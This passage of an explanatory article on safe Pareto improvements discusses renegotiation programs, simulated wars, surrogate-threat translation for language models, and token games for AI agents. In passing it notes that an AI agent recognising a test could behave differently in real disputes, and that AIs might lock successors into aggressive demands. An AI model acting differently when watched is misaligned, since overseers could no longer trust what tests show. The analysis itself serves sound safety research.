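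In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting takes place and both players get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own player's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both renegotiation functions turn every such disagreement into Slot 3, the players get 1 each instead of 0. If the default programs would have agreed on Slot 1, nothing changes.

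If two programs propose different improvements, they fall back on the default, so the players lose the benefit but end up no worse off. They can end up worse off if one program misreads the other. Suppose the default programs would have agreed on Slot 1, but the second program wrongly calculates that they would have disagreed and moves to Slot 3. The players then choose different slots and each get 0, instead of 3 and 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs read each other's code precisely, and leave weaker assumptions to future work.

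In another version, the proposals needn't be identical. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and that set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. The first assistant could accept Slot 1 and anything no better than Slot 1 for either player, which includes Slot 3. It could then settle on Slot 3 with a stubborn counterpart without giving up Slot 1 against a more flexible one.

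Under certain assumptions about beliefs, players will want to use programs that guarantee them at least their worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in this example. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the current version encourages exploitation because it offers this fallback unconditionally. The center plans to rework it.

### Simulated conflict

Two agents can also bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a form of renegotiation. The replacement can still be harmful, as long as it is less bad than the conflict it replaces. In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs,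 both keep their demands, but if they can't agree, each attempts a takeover without doomsday devices.

A simulation can sometimes pick the wrong winner without leaving either country worse off on average than a real war would, because real wars do damage. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, the winner takes all of it, and a war does 3 worth of damage to each side. A real war leaves the winner with 7 and the loser with −3, while an accurate simulation gives them 10 and 0. If the simulation picks the wrong winner 30 percent of the time, the country that would have won the war gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, the same as it would get by fighting. A higher error rate would leave it worse off. In general, the highest tolerable error rate is the damage to each side divided by the value of the territory, so the simulation must be more accurate when a war would do little damage relative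 to that value.

This tolerance doesn't depend on any beliefs about who would have won or how likely war was. Countries that would have reached a deal never run the simulation, so its errors can't hurt them. In the Demand Game, by contrast, errors can hurt a country that would have won peacefully and has no margin to make up for them.

### Responding to a translated threat

The three-step method of Oesterheld and colleagues applies the same idea to a single agent. It detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary threat, and prompts the model for a response in a new context. If detection and translation are perfect, the model responds exactly as it would have to the ordinary threat, because that is the only threat in its context. If it randomizes, it gives in with the same probability.

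Carrying out all three steps in one long context gives no such assurance. For example, an explanation of surrogate goals might lead the model to write like a game theory text.

With separate contexts, the mismatch depends on two error rates that people can measure directly. If the first prompt misses 2 percent of surrogate threats and the second mistranslates 3 percent, the response fails to match in at most 5 percent of cases. The true figure may be lower, since the model may make the same choice despite a bad translation. If the agent can do more than give in or refuse, its response may also need translating back, and errors in that step add to the total.

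The two errors hurt different people. An agent that misses a surrogate threat will probably refuse, because burning money doesn't hurt its principal, and the threatener then loses. The principal loses if a translation makes the threat sound worse than it should, since the agent can then give in too readily. A threatener who can choose the wording will look for translations of this kind, so the 5 percent measured on ordinary examples may not hold.

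### Will agents bargain harder?

Conversion preserves the decision that goes into it, but an agent that expects a harmless simulation instead of a war may demand more from the start, which economists call moral hazard. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes participation independence and foreknowledge independence as safeguards. An agent meets participation independence but not foreknowledge independence if it demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out.

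Under participation independence, a counterpart that joins the SPI faces the same demand as one that refuses, so joining doesn't weaken its position. Renegotiation programs satisfy this condition because the players submit them independently and the default program sets the demands either way.

Foreknowledge independence is the contested condition, because the argument for it is less clear. One reason for it is that it protects people who don't use SPIs. Suppose such a counterpart demands 45 percent of the pie. The agent could demand 50 percent without causing a conflict, but if it demands 60 percent because it expected an SPI to soften any conflict, the demands are incompatible and no SPI softens the result. Foreknowledge independence rules out that higher demand. But a counterpart deciding whether to join an SPI compares joining with refusing, and participation independence already covers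 that comparison.

Both conditions depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. A counterpart that joins the SPI and faces a demand for 60 percent can't tell from the demand alone whether the agent would have demanded 50 percent if it had refused. Without a way to check, the counterpart may refuse to join for fear of inviting a higher demand.

A counterpart who can read a program's code can check participation independence by looking at what the program does when somebody refuses. Foreknowledge independence is harder to check, because the code doesn't show what program its author would have submitted if they had expected something different. If an AI agent sets the demands, an experimenter can test both conditions by running copies of it. One copy meets a counterpart that takes part, another meets one that refuses, and a third learns of the refusal before choosing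 its demands. An agent that recognises the test could still behave differently in a real dispute.

Being able to make binding, readable commitments also carries risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may make this commitment before either learns what the other has done.

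### Making a mismatch less costly

When a design needs a second game, the players can raise its error tolerance by removing the worst outcome. In the *v* + 1 token game for Chicken with Concede, a winner gets 6 and a loser 2, both get 4 if both swerve, and both get −8 after a clash. Suppose the representatives play for these payoffs, but the principals agree that after a clash they will play (Dare, Concede) and split the 8 equally. The lowest payoff a principal can get is then 2 instead of −8, and the tolerance calculated without beliefs about default play rises from 7.1 percent to (6 − 5)/(6 − 2), or 25 percent.

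This works only if the representatives still treat a clash as worth −8. A representative that played for the principals' real payoffs would always choose TD, because a clash would no longer deter it. Even then, no principal would end up more than 1 below the default. For example, a principal might get 4 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 3. The drawback is that each side has to verify which payoffs the other's representative is playing for.

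In *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025) study a related requirement for the design of group decision rules. Their planner wants a game's equilibria to produce certain outcomes in each state of the world, and also specifies a wider set of acceptable outcomes for each state. The game is safe if the outcome stays within this set even when up to *k* players deviate from equilibrium in any way. The planner may want this protection in case players make mistakes or the planner has misjudged the situation.

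For an SPI, one could call an outcome acceptable if it leaves everyone at least as well off as by default. Token games for Chicken with Concede can't meet this standard even for *k* = 1. If one driver would have won, a single wrong move by the other can produce a double TD. Either driver could be the one who would have won, so a double TD would have to give each of them at least 5, but no outcome gives the two drivers more than 8 in total. If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the game with the harmless clash meets the standard for *k* = 1. In the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game, a player can lose 7 from a single wrong move.

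Safety also restricts what a planner can achieve. Chopra and colleagues cite an earlier result by Gavan and Penta that a planner who accepts only one outcome in each state has to choose the same outcome in every state. A simple SPI that fixes one outcome in advance is similar, because it ignores who would have won. Chopra and colleagues also identify rules that a planner can implement without a safety requirement but not with even the weakest one. Their general method works when *k* is less than half the number of players, so it can't protect a two-player dispute against even one deviation.

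Simple SPIs tolerate any mismatch between undominated actions, but they are rare. When a game has none, players can settle for a smaller improvement that leaves everyone some margin for error. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that linear programming can find the token game whose smallest gain, across all players and outcomes, is as large as possible. For Chicken with Concede, this is the *v* + 1 game, which gives each player exactly 1 more at every outcome. If all four default outcomes are equally likely, the two players together gain 2 on average, compared with 5 in the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game.

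Committing to burn utility makes more token games possible, but it doesn't provide a margin for error for both players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no SPI from ordinary token games, money burning can create one that benefits only one player. The other player gains nothing, so they still have no room for error.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment *ex post verifiable* if an observer can detect a breach by watching what the players do. The promises behind a token game meet this condition if the players use a public coin toss or similar device for any lottery. A court can enforce such an agreement, or the players may keep it to protect their reputations.

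These checks can prevent mismatches caused by cheating. In the Demand Game with a 2 percent chance of war, the possibility of a secret army lowers the tolerance from 6 to 1.2 percent. If the countries can detect secret armies and a penalty reliably deters them from raising one, the tolerance returns to 6 percent. Without the penalty, discovering the army after an invasion doesn't help much.

The checks can't show whether a player who wrote TS would have swerved in the original game. A player keeps the agreement by choosing either symbol and then doing what the result requires. A language model that cooperates less when the actions are called Circle and Square can therefore cause a mismatch without breaking the agreement.

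Players can also promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can add loopholes, which always benefits her, so Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice publicly promises to leave out loopholes, Bob no longer has a reason to insist on one. Under a more complicated contract without loopholes, each gets exactly 1 more than by default, whatever they both demand.

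This SPI avoids some common sources of mismatch because the demands keep their names and the differences between payoffs stay the same. Both players have a margin of 1 everywhere, and each player's payoffs range from 2 to 7, so the tolerance that requires no beliefs about default play is 1/(7 − 2), or 20 percent.

However, in the published payoffs, Bob does equally well with a simple or a complicated contract once Alice has given up loopholes, so strict dominance doesn't rule out that he still insists on a simple one. Alice would then get 1 less than by default for every combination of demands. The players can prevent this if Bob promises to accept a complicated contract, a promise that an observer can also check.

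Suitable disarmaments can be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has any SPI of this kind is NP-complete, whereas whether a token game with lotteries provides an SPI can be checked efficiently with linear programming.

### What each design costs

| Design | What still has to match | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation programs | Demands with and without the SPI | Both sides need readable code and binding commitments |
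| Simulated conflict | Demands, and the winners of the real and simulated wars | Both sides must commit to accept the result |
| Translated threats | The translated threat and the ordinary threat it stands for | The threatener must trust the agent's response |
| Clash made harmless to principals | Representatives' play in the two games | Both sides must verify what the representatives want |
| Simple SPI | Nothing, if representatives avoid dominated actions | Few games have one |
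| Token game with a margin everywhere | Play in the two games | Smaller gains and a more painful clash |
| Token game with an outside bettor | Play in the two games, before and after the sale | Somebody outside the game must put up money |
| Disarmament | Play before and after removing actions | Suitable games may be rare, and somebody must enforce the promise |

People who bargain for themselves can't offer readable code or proof of their default decision. If their dispute has no simple SPI, a token game or disarmament with some margin for both sides is probably their best option. Principals who use AI agents can also choose a conversion design if the other side can inspect the agents. This design doesn't require the agents to play two games alike, but it does require them to make the same demands they would have made without the SPI.
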